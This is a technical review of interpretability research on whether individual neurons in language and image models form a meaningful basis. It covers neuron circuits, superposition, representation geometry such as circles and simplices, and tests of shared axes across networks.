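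Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated each neuron's contribution from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If the activation rises from 1 to 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the preference, the estimated contribution is 1. This estimate is inaccurate when nonlinearities change the rate as the activation changes. The researchers therefore used integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averaging the rate at ten points between the two activations.

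Their preferred method, RelP, needs only one backward pass through the network. It treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by the number it applied to the current input, which makes most of the network linear. The MLP remains nonlinear because it multiplies two signals together. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. RelP halves these gradients so that the contributions add up to 6. The simplification affects only the choice of neurons, because the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

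About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. These counts treat the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in total. Neurons matched the SAE features with RelP but needed somewhat larger circuits with integrated gradients. The results held when the researchers chose the neurons without using the paired sentences. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, neurons came close to SAEs, including one with about 65,000 features per layer.

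SAEs had one advantage in this comparison. An SAE reproduces a layer's activations only approximately, and Arora and colleagues allowed a circuit to include the leftover error as a single unit, which can contain anything the SAE failed to capture. Circuits made of neurons have no such unit, because neurons reproduce the layer exactly.

Earlier studies found that circuits built from neurons were much larger than those built from SAE features, but those studies measured the MLP's output after it was mapped back to the residual stream's dimensions. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons themselves, just after the nonlinearity, and found circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. They attribute this to the elementwise nonlinearity, which gives the neurons a privileged basis. But each of Llama's MLP layers has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates, so the difference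 in circuit size reflects the number of coordinates and where they were measured as well as the choice of axes.

Comparing the neuron activations with a rotated copy would isolate the effect of the axes. Suppose the activations of two neurons change by (2, 0) between two sentences, and the output responds to them at rates (3, 1).

| | Neuron axes | Axes rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activation | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
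| Response of the output | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Estimated contributions | (6, 0) | (2, 4) |

The total is 6 either way, because rotation preserves dot products. Before the rotation, one neuron accounts for the whole total, but afterward we need both units. If the same happened across thousands of neurons, the rotated circuit would be much larger than the original. But if it were just as small, the original circuit's size wouldn't be evidence that neurons are special. Arora and colleagues report comparisons with MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream and SAEs, but not with rotated neurons.

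### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement is a simple grammatical task, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier found units for these steps in a different model, using features learned by cross-layer transcoders.

In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, RelP picked out 257 neurons with large contributions. Using automatic descriptions of what each neuron responds to, the researchers selected 23 and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model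 name the capitals of other states.

Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions in the dataset. That is good evidence that the neuron does something specific in these questions. The evidence for the whole circuit is weaker, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons for their meaningful descriptions and gave each group whichever multiplier worked. They also left out 12 neurons that were active on every dataset. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen groups of neurons, or with directions in a rotated layer, would show how often such effects arise by chance.

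Using 10,000 addition problems, researchers searched for neurons that tracked the last digit of the answer. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron whose contribution separated answers ending in that digit from the rest. Given a random problem from each group, the neuron's contribution would rank the two in the same order at least 90 per cent of the time. The model thus has neurons that track a property not stated in the question. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such good separation over 10,000 problems, but a search through an equally large set of rotated directions might also find some that separate the digits.

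### Why a small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons

A neuron can have a clear role in one task and still respond to unrelated things elsewhere. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural subjects and tax forms. None of the sentences in the agreement test mentions tax forms, so within the test the neuron tracks only whether the subject is plural. We could build a faithful circuit from 100 such neurons, each with a different second use, and the test would not reveal any of those uses.

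Arora and colleagues' own circuit contains neurons that may be like this. One in layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to". Another is positive at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in German and Ukrainian. We could call the second neuron a plural detector with two signs, or two detectors that share a neuron, but its place in the circuit is the same either way.

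Fixing the other neurons at their averages also helps keep the circuit small. Every test sentence needs a verb next, so the neurons' average activations over those sentences still lead the model to produce one. The circuit only has to determine whether the verb should be singular or plural, which is what varies between sentences. Small circuits for narrow tasks are therefore compatible with superposition. If features are sparse, a single task will involve few of them, and the others that share the same neurons will mostly be inactive.

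The connections between the neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the largest contributions, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Whether the same neurons serve every example

If a set of neurons explains how a model does a task, we might expect the same neurons to matter each time. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they defined the circuit as the 10 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated contributions. They then measured what share of each circuit consisted of neurons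 that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits.

The median was 4.5 per cent with RelP and 3.9 per cent with a version of integrated gradients. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the figures were 78 and 89 per cent. The neuron figures are low but above chance. The models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so 4 per cent of a circuit is still around 1,000 neurons. If each example's circuit were random, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples. Removing the recurring neurons also reduced accuracy more than removing an equal number of other neurons, though this varied by task.

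The recurring neurons were specific to their task. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on that task far more than removing another task's neurons. When circuits were made of whole heads and blocks, it hardly mattered which task's circuit the researchers removed. The difference in lost accuracy was only 0.7 percentage points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with RelP.

The neurons may have clear meanings despite the low consistency. Perfectly monosemantic neurons for Texas and Ohio would appear in different examples of the capitals task. Arora and colleagues instead looked for a set of neurons with large *average* effects on sentences that share a template, and such a set can exist alongside thousands of neurons that matter only for particular examples. Li and Subramani also found preliminary evidence that circuits built from learned features do no better on these two tests, so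 the weakness may not be specific to neurons.

More troublingly, two attribution methods, RelP and integrated gradients, chose mostly different neurons for the same task. Only 16 per cent of the neurons chosen by either method were chosen by both. Claims about which neurons implement a behaviour therefore depend heavily on the method, even when both methods find circuits that affect the output.

### The 2026 case for returning to neurons

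In an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata goes much further than Arora and colleagues. Cammarata helped find some of the best-known polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, but now argues that researchers misread them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata reinterprets a neuron that responds to cats and cars as a detector for a V shape found in both.

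Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's later layers on the network's architecture. After changing it to help deep layers learn, while keeping the model size and training data the same, Cammarata found that at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated things. Superposition predicts that shrinking a layer forces unrelated features together, so this is evidence against it, at least for this kind of network.

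The essay estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a separate clear job for each sign counts as two clean poles. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things.

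These percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata notes that they depend on where one draws the line between strong and weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The cat-and-car neuron may detect a V shape, but many pairs of objects share some property, so finding one is weak evidence that the neuron detects it. The evidence is stronger if the description correctly predicts something new, for instance that the neuron will respond to a V-shaped object that is neither a cat nor a car.

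Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, run tests of this kind. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs ("experts"). Language models wrote descriptions of neurons, and other tests measured how useful the descriptions were:

- A judge that read a description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
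- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73 per cent of the damage that removing the neuron caused, measured against the most that could be undone.
- Text written from a description could activate the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds only to court rulings about fishing rights, the description "legal text" would separate its passages from random ones almost perfectly. Using other legal passages for comparison would make the test harder. The simulation test is more demanding because it requires the right activation at each token and measures the effect on the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had either one computational role or one that mattered far more than the others. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

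### How many neurons a model uses at once

Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92 per cent of the experts' activations to zero for each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Along random directions in a wide layer, the activations would look Gaussian, and the strongest 7.8 per cent of the coordinates would hold only about 38 per cent of the vector's squared length. Setting the rest to zero would probably do much more harm, so the small rise in loss suggests that the activations are far from evenly spread over the neurons.

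inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But because the larger models have so many more neurons, the number needed for each token rose in every family of ordinary (dense) models.

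| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

So an explanation of how a large model predicts one token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a one-line description. The circuits of 100 neurons can be smaller because they only have to account for the difference between two verbs.

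The figure for Goodfire's model also depends on whether we count the expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. inneratom-ai calculate that with this expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons.

Neurons in experts may look selective partly because the router sorts tokens between experts. A neuron in an expert that receives mostly computer code will respond mostly to code, whatever direction it represents. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet repeated this on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

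### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines what a neuron contributes. An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about who wrote one of the Gospels and in seemingly unrelated text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description based on the text that activates this neuron didn't mention "John".

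Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts *at once* in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not show that 99 per cent of neurons are monosemantic. Superposition of sparse features predicts neurons that promote one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, and this test would count only one concept each time. Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning or two depends on whether we define a feature by the word or by what it refers to, as with the neurons for the word "bank" that Ait Hou and Hwa studied.

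They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This partly supports the main objection of Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher who expects language models to spread their computations over many neurons. Heimersheim accepts that neurons may be more monosemantic than researchers had thought, but argues that language models seem to perform more independent computations, including recalling facts, than they have neurons. If so, single-purpose neurons can't perform them all. This remains an expectation because nobody has counted those computations.

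Heimersheim is also unconvinced by experiments that shrink a layer to as few as ten neurons and find no superposition, arguing that superposition works well only with many neurons. The toy models only partly support this, because they showed superposition in very few dimensions when features were sparse enough. If features in a small image network are active much more often than those in a language model, finding no superposition in the image network would be weak evidence about the language model.

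Others doubt that the essay's claims amount to understanding a model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts at Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the workings of top models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unusual situations, so the choice of prompts matters. A rare second use of a neuron adds almost nothing to the average loss on ordinary text, but it could be the use that matters when a model does something unexpected.

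### What a fair comparison needs

The sets of directions being compared should be the same size. A set of 65,000 learned features is more likely than a layer of 14,000 neurons to contain a good match for a given concept, simply because it is larger. The same rule for ignoring weak activations should also apply to every set.

Researchers should fix the directions before they see the task. In the two-neuron example, an axis along (3, 1), the direction to which the output responds most strongly, would carry the entire contribution of 6. We could find such an axis for almost any task in any layer, so a small circuit is informative only if the same axes also give small circuits for tasks that weren't used to choose them. Neuron directions are always fixed before the task is seen, and so are SAE directions if the SAE's training didn't use the task.

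Random rotations are the natural control for testing whether the neuron axes are special, but they can't show on their own that training gave those axes meaning. Many language models compute each neuron's activation by multiplying two signals, one of which has passed through a nonlinearity. Suppose the nonlinearity is a ReLU and the two signals are independent Gaussians with mean zero before it is applied, as they might roughly be in an untrained network. Half of the neurons then output zero on a typical input, and the activations have a kurtosis of 18. After a random rotation of a wide layer, the kurtosis is close to 3. The neurons are therefore much sparser than random directions before training. To show that training contributed, we would have to find a larger gap between neurons and rotated directions in the trained network than in the untrained one.

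The comparison should also test what each direction does, using changes of equal size. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as adding directions trained for that purpose. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat searches by keyword or similarity but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons by reading descriptions and example texts, without any training, so people can find usable information in neurons. The classifiers' advantage suggests that information about harmful text is also spread across directions that no single neuron captures.

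## How labels, data and use arrange feature directions

When a feature is spread across many neurons, labels, the statistics of the data and the way later layers use the feature can all influence the angles between its direction and those of other features. Rotation preserves these angles, so the influences can be strong even in a layer where no axis is special.

### Labels can arrange classes in a simplex

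People often keep training an image classifier after it classifies every training image correctly, because the cross-entropy loss can still fall. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan and colleagues tracked the layer before the output during this stage. Activations for images of the same class clustered around their average, the class mean. The class means moved towards equal distances from the overall average, with equal angles between every pair, and the output layer's weight vector for each class became proportional to that class's mean. Under this pattern, called neural collapse, the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean, as *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) explains.

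We can work out the angle between the class means. Measure each mean from the overall average and rescale it to length 1. If the K resulting vectors add up to zero and every pair has the same dot product c, then the squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1).

The vectors point to the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. With ten classes, any two of them are about 96 degrees apart, and with 1,000 they are within a tenth of a degree of perpendicular.

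For three classes, c is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees. Suppose the means are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the output layer uses the same vectors as its weights. An image whose features lie at the first mean scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. If we rotate both the means and the weights by 90 degrees, the first mean moves to the second axis and the scores stay the same.

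A ReLU doesn't settle the orientation either. Here are two ways for three neurons to represent three classes without negative activations.

| | One class per neuron | Two classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Dogs | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Lorries | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Cosine between means, measured from the overall average | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Average squared length | 1 | 2 |

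Both layers show perfect neural collapse, but every neuron in the second responds to two classes. Neural collapse alone is compatible with either layer, but a penalty on activity would favour the first.

The simplex also doesn't reflect how similar the classes are. Cats end up as far from dogs as from lorries, because every pair of labels is equally far apart. Training labels are usually one-hot vectors, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first class and (0, 1, 0) for the second. Bird points out that this format is a choice of axes, and speculates that it may be connected to neural collapse.

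One-hot labels keep the same form when the classes are reordered. This symmetry might explain why the class means spread out evenly, but not why a class would line up with a neuron in the previous layer. Researchers could test Bird's suggestion by using labels that place some classes closer together and checking whether the means of those classes also move closer together.

A regular simplex of K classes needs at least K − 1 dimensions. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a more general hypothesis, in which the classes spread over a sphere with as much distance between them as possible. A language model usually has too few dimensions for a simplex, because its classes are the tokens it might predict, and there are many more tokens than dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* also lists consistent labels and training towards zero loss among the conditions for neural collapse,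 but ordinary text doesn't provide consistent labels, because the same opening can continue with different words.

### Measuring the angles between concepts

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) make this precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". A language model has an output vector for every word and scores each word by the dot product of its output vector with the final activation vector. The hypothesis holds for a concept if the differences between the output vectors for all such pairs point the same way. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that this direction can then serve as a linear probe for the concept. Adding a corresponding direction to the activations changes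 the concept in the model's output.

The function that a model computes doesn't determine the angle between two concepts. Any invertible change of coordinates leaves the model's scores the same if the output vectors and activation vectors change to match, but it can alter the angle.

Park, Choe and Veitch respond by choosing a different inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. They require concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, to be perpendicular under this rule. In practice they use

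⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, with "man" at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 0), "homme" at (1, 1) and "femme" at (2, 1). The gender direction is u = (1, 0) and the language direction is v = (1, 1), so the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. If C is the covariance matrix of the four word vectors, then C⁻¹v = (0, 4). The two directions are therefore perpendicular under the inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v, which equals 0.

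In Llama-2-7B, most pairs of concepts they tested were close to perpendicular by this measure, except for some related concepts, such as different verb forms. These exceptions are more informative than the other pairs, because we would expect unrelated concepts to be nearly perpendicular anyway. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. The four-word example also shows that this inner product makes two concepts perpendicular whenever they vary independently across the vocabulary, even if the ordinary angle between them is small.

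*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the account to concepts such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. It represents each of these concepts as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. Changing "bird" to "mammal" shouldn't affect how strongly the model treats something as an animal, so the theory predicts that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

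For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.6 because they share the "animal" component. The theory also predicts that the vectors for a set of categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a simplex, which needn't be regular.

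The researchers estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found the predicted pattern in Gemma and Llama 3 models. However, such patterns can be easy to find in high-dimensional spaces. If a category has fewer words than the space has dimensions, we can generally find a vector that has the same dot product with every word in the category, even if we chose the words at random. A random set of words and a random subset of it could then show the same right angle as "animal" and "mammal". The strongest tests therefore use words that weren't used to estimate the vectors, and compare real categories with random ones.

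### Correlated features can share a direction

Toy models usually make their features independent, which favours spreading the feature directions apart. Correlations can reverse this. Consider again a network that stores two features in one dimension, where each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Let q be the probability that both are present and s the probability that exactly one is.

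If the features point in opposite directions, the network makes errors only when both are present, and its expected squared error is 2q. If they point in the same direction and the network outputs half their sum for each, it makes errors only when exactly one is present, and the expected squared error is s/2. The same direction is better when s is less than 4q, which means the features appear together in more than a fifth of the inputs that contain at least one of them.

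| Each feature is present in 10% of inputs | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Features that appear together half the time | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Prieto and colleagues studied networks that compress lists of the words in real passages. These networks gave similar directions to words that often appear together, so each word's presence strengthened the readings of the others. The overlap that causes errors between independent features can therefore help the network when features are correlated. Weight decay made these arrangements more common.

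Correlations can also arrange features in a circle. Suppose that how often two months appear in the same passage depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February then have the same relationship as June and July, so moving every month forward by one leaves the statistics unchanged. The covariance matrix of the months has the same symmetry, and a standard result says that waves around the year are its principal directions. If the slowest wave explains the most variation after we subtract the average, the best two-dimensional summary places month k at

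(cos(2πk/12), sin(2πk/12)).

Neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87, and months half a year apart point in opposite directions. The statistics don't determine the circle's orientation, so we could rotate it by any amount.

Karkada and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations* that such symmetries produce these shapes in word-embedding models. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. For instance, if "snow" appears more often near "January" and "February" than near "July", it links the two winter months even if they never appear in the same sentence.

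### Some features may be curves

If a model represents the months as a circle, the circle could be counted as twelve features, two or one. Engels and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into independent parts or into simpler features that never occur together.

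A point on a circle has coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). If every angle θ is equally likely, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because when the first is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, since the circle looks the same after any rotation. Coordinates that represented redness and roundness, by contrast, might be independent.

Engels and colleagues looked for groups of similar directions in sparse autoencoders and found that the days of the week and the months of the year form circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they replaced the circular part of one day's activation with that of another day, the model's answer moved towards the correct answer for the new day. This suggests that the models use the circle to answer these questions.

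Language models seem to represent numbers with a more complicated shape. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the activations for whole numbers below 100 with a helix. It combines a straight line, along which numbers increase, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The helix is useful for addition because adding two numbers adds their angles. On the circle that repeats every 10, 37 is at 0.7 of a turn and 25 is at 0.5. The sum is 1.2 turns, which is the same position as 0.2 and gives 2, the last digit of 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that three mid-sized language models add numbers roughly this way.

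A ring of points doesn't prove that a feature is a curve. The toy models produced polygons by spreading separate features apart, and seven separate features for the days of the week could form a ring too. Calendar order is better evidence. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, if we ignore starting point and direction, so independent features would have a 1 in 360 chance of landing in that order. For months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. But correlations between separate features could also put them in order.

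Researchers need to examine the points between the named days, and how the model uses them, to distinguish a curve from a bundle of directions. If the days form a continuous curve, "late on Monday evening" should fall between Monday and Tuesday, and points between two days should have a sensible effect on the output. The centre of the circle should be mostly empty, whereas a bundle of separate features could produce points there by activating Monday and Thursday weakly at the same time. If the model calculates with the angle, rotating the circle by a seventh of a turn should shift its answer by one day, whatever the starting day. Separate rules for each day would not necessarily produce such a consistent shift.

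Black and colleagues propose regions of activation space, called polytopes, as another alternative to directions. A ReLU network computes a single linear map until a neuron switches on or off, so its neurons divide the space into regions with flat boundaries. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(v₁ − 1) and ReLU(v₂ − 1). The vector (1.2, 0.6) activates only the first neuron. Doubling it to (2.4, 1.2) keeps its direction but activates both neurons, which puts it in a different region. Without the constants, every boundary in the next layer would pass through the origin, so changing a vector's length could not move it across one.

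Black and colleagues found that boundaries between regions were denser where the meaning of the activations changed, and that some regions had a single meaning even when directions didn't. Because n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, researchers have to group the regions before describing them. Smooth activation functions such as GELU don't create sharp boundaries. Regions may be most useful for explaining where a direction stops having its usual effect.

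### Directions that are special because of their content

Elhage and colleagues found in 2023 that some fixed coordinates of the residual stream have unusual values. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* argues that a direction can also be special because of its content. Its author, Nelson Guda, uses the output vector of the model's predicted next token as an anchor, so the anchor changes with the prediction. If the prediction is "Paris", the anchor is the vector for "Paris".

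Guda removes the part of each activation vector that lies along the anchor, then ranks the remaining directions by how much the activations vary along them across prompts. The few with the most variation form a leading group, the next ten or so form a middle group, and thousands remain. On short questions with fixed answers, the leading group had about four effective dimensions in ten instruction-tuned models. This number didn't grow with the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192 coordinates.

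The number may depend more on the prompts than on the models, since it rose to about 14 on open-ended prompts. In a post about the work, Guda reports that rewording the questions barely changed the amount of variation, but that including more genuinely different items spread the variation over more dimensions.

Guda also scrambled each group of directions while the models were writing, by applying a fixed random rotation within the group at every step.

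| Directions scrambled | Average number of tokens before the output changed | Outputs that became a different kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Leading group | 1.2 | 42% |
| Middle group | 5.6 | 9% |
| 12 random directions | 22.9 | 1.5% |

A different kind of response might be advice on writing a story instead of the story itself. The striking contrast between the leading and middle groups might not depend on the anchor. Guda chose the leading group for its large variation, so scrambling it probably moves the activation vector further. The random control matched the number of directions but not the distance moved.

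The anchor was about 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, which Guda interprets as a way for models to keep other computations from disturbing the prediction. But a random direction could give the same result. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction would typically be 87 degrees from the space spanned by 12 perpendicular directions and 84 degrees from the space spanned by 45. If the angle was measured to a single direction instead, a random direction would typically be more than 89 degrees away, so the anchor would be slightly closer to the main directions than expected by chance. The measurement needs to be compared with a random baseline before it can support Guda's interpretation.

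If the anchor contains little of the variation, removing it should barely change how the other directions rank, and the leading group could be almost the same as the ordinary principal components. Still, when Guda measured how tightly activations cluster within each group, the contrast between groups was stronger with the anchor than with principal components in all 30 combinations of model and prompt set. But the comparison changed both the anchor and how the groups were constructed. Guda acknowledges that the decisive test, using another token's vector or a random direction as the anchor, has not been done.

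In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also look for directions associated with words, but a word's direction can differ between layers. Guda calls this work concurrent, so the proposal doesn't build on it. For each layer, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues calculate a matrix J that describes how a small change to the residual stream affects the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over current and later tokens. If u is a word's output vector, the word's direction in that layer is Jᵀu.

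Suppose later layers swap the two coordinates of a stream, and the output vector u for "Paris" is (1, 0). A change along (0, 1) in a layer before the swap then makes "Paris" more likely, so Jᵀu is (0, 1) there. Guda's method would use (1, 0) both before and after the swap, so it could miss the relevant direction in the earlier layer.

There are more of these word vectors than dimensions, so together they may span the whole stream. The researchers therefore looked at combinations of only a few, usually no more than 25. These accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations but had a large influence on what the model could report. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the representation of each concept into a part made from word vectors and a remainder, then tried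 using each part to replace the model's choice with another item. With changes of equal size, the part made from word vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

This result is partly expected, because the researchers defined the word vectors by their effect on the output. More surprisingly, removing the most active word vectors reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero in the strongest test, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The directions therefore seem to matter for some internal computation as well as for choosing the next word.

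The researchers also searched for attention heads that copy word vectors from one token to another. As a control, they repeated the search with a randomly rotated version of the vectors, which had the same lengths and angles but a different relationship to the model's weights. The heads found for the real vectors copied them much more strongly and accurately than the heads found for the rotated vectors did for theirs. Lengths and angles can't explain this difference, so it is good evidence that the weights act differently on the real vectors' directions, although the tests covered only Claude models.

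Neither kind of content-based direction needs a special coordinate axis, because both would rotate with the residual stream if we rotated it. Content can therefore make a direction special whether the model was trained with SGD or Adam.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared word vectors with the directions in which individual MLP neurons write to the stream. In the middle layers, the next MLP block responded up to about ten times as strongly to word vectors as to random directions, but no more strongly to the neurons' output directions than to random ones. Some of the stronger response to word vectors may come from how they are defined, since a direction that later layers amplify tends to have a larger effect on the output. Single neurons may still matter, because several writing together could produce a word vector that none of them produces alone.

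## Do independently trained networks and brains share axes?

If directions are special only because of what they represent, we should not expect separately trained networks to develop similar individual units. If they do, something in the architecture, the training or the task must favour particular axes, and the same ones each time. Researchers can test whether networks share similar units without deciding in advance what counts as a feature.

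### Match the units, then rotate one network

To test whether two networks, A and B, share axes, researchers show both the same inputs. For each unit in B, they find the unit in A whose activations correlate with it most strongly, then average these correlations to get a score. They then rotate A's activation vectors and match the units again. Rotation leaves A's geometry unchanged, so a drop in the score means the networks have more in common than geometry.

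Suppose redness and roundness vary independently and by the same amount. A has one neuron for each property, and B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Every neuron has a perfect match, so the score is 1. Rotating A by 45 degrees turns its neurons into equal mixtures of redness and roundness. Each of B's neurons then has a correlation of 0.71 with its best match, ignoring sign.

A single rotation is weak evidence, because it can improve the match as well as worsen it. If B's axes were 30 degrees away from A's, the score would start at 0.87, and rotating A to line up with B would raise it to 1. For two neurons, the score averages 0.90 over all rotations. If each network's orientation is arbitrary, the unrotated scores should also average 0.90 over many pairs of networks.

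Khosla and Williams call this the "arbitrary basis hypothesis". Under their "convergent basis hypothesis", networks that start from different random weights develop similar units, so rotating one network's axes should usually make the match worse. They apply each random rotation gradually and check whether the match score declines steadily. In the example, the score would fall to 0.92 at 22.5 degrees and eventually to 0.71.

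The matching rule also affects the result. Suppose network X has neurons for redness and roundness, Y has neurons for fur and wheels, and Z has all four. If each neuron in X and Y is paired with its most similar neuron in Z, both networks match Z perfectly, although they have nothing in common with each other. A wide network can look similar to almost anything under this rule.

Khosla and Williams's soft matching prevents this by giving every network the same total weight and dividing it equally among its neurons. Each neuron in X has a weight of 1/2, and each neuron in Z has a weight of 1/4. X's redness neuron can therefore pair only half its weight with Z's redness neuron, and the other half has to go to neurons that don't match. The score is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. For two networks of the same size, soft matching reduces to finding the best one-to-one pairing.

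### Image networks and sensory cortex

Many of the 64 first-layer filters in AlexNet, an image classifier, detect edges. After Khosla and Williams rotated the 64 filters at random, few signs of edge detection remained.

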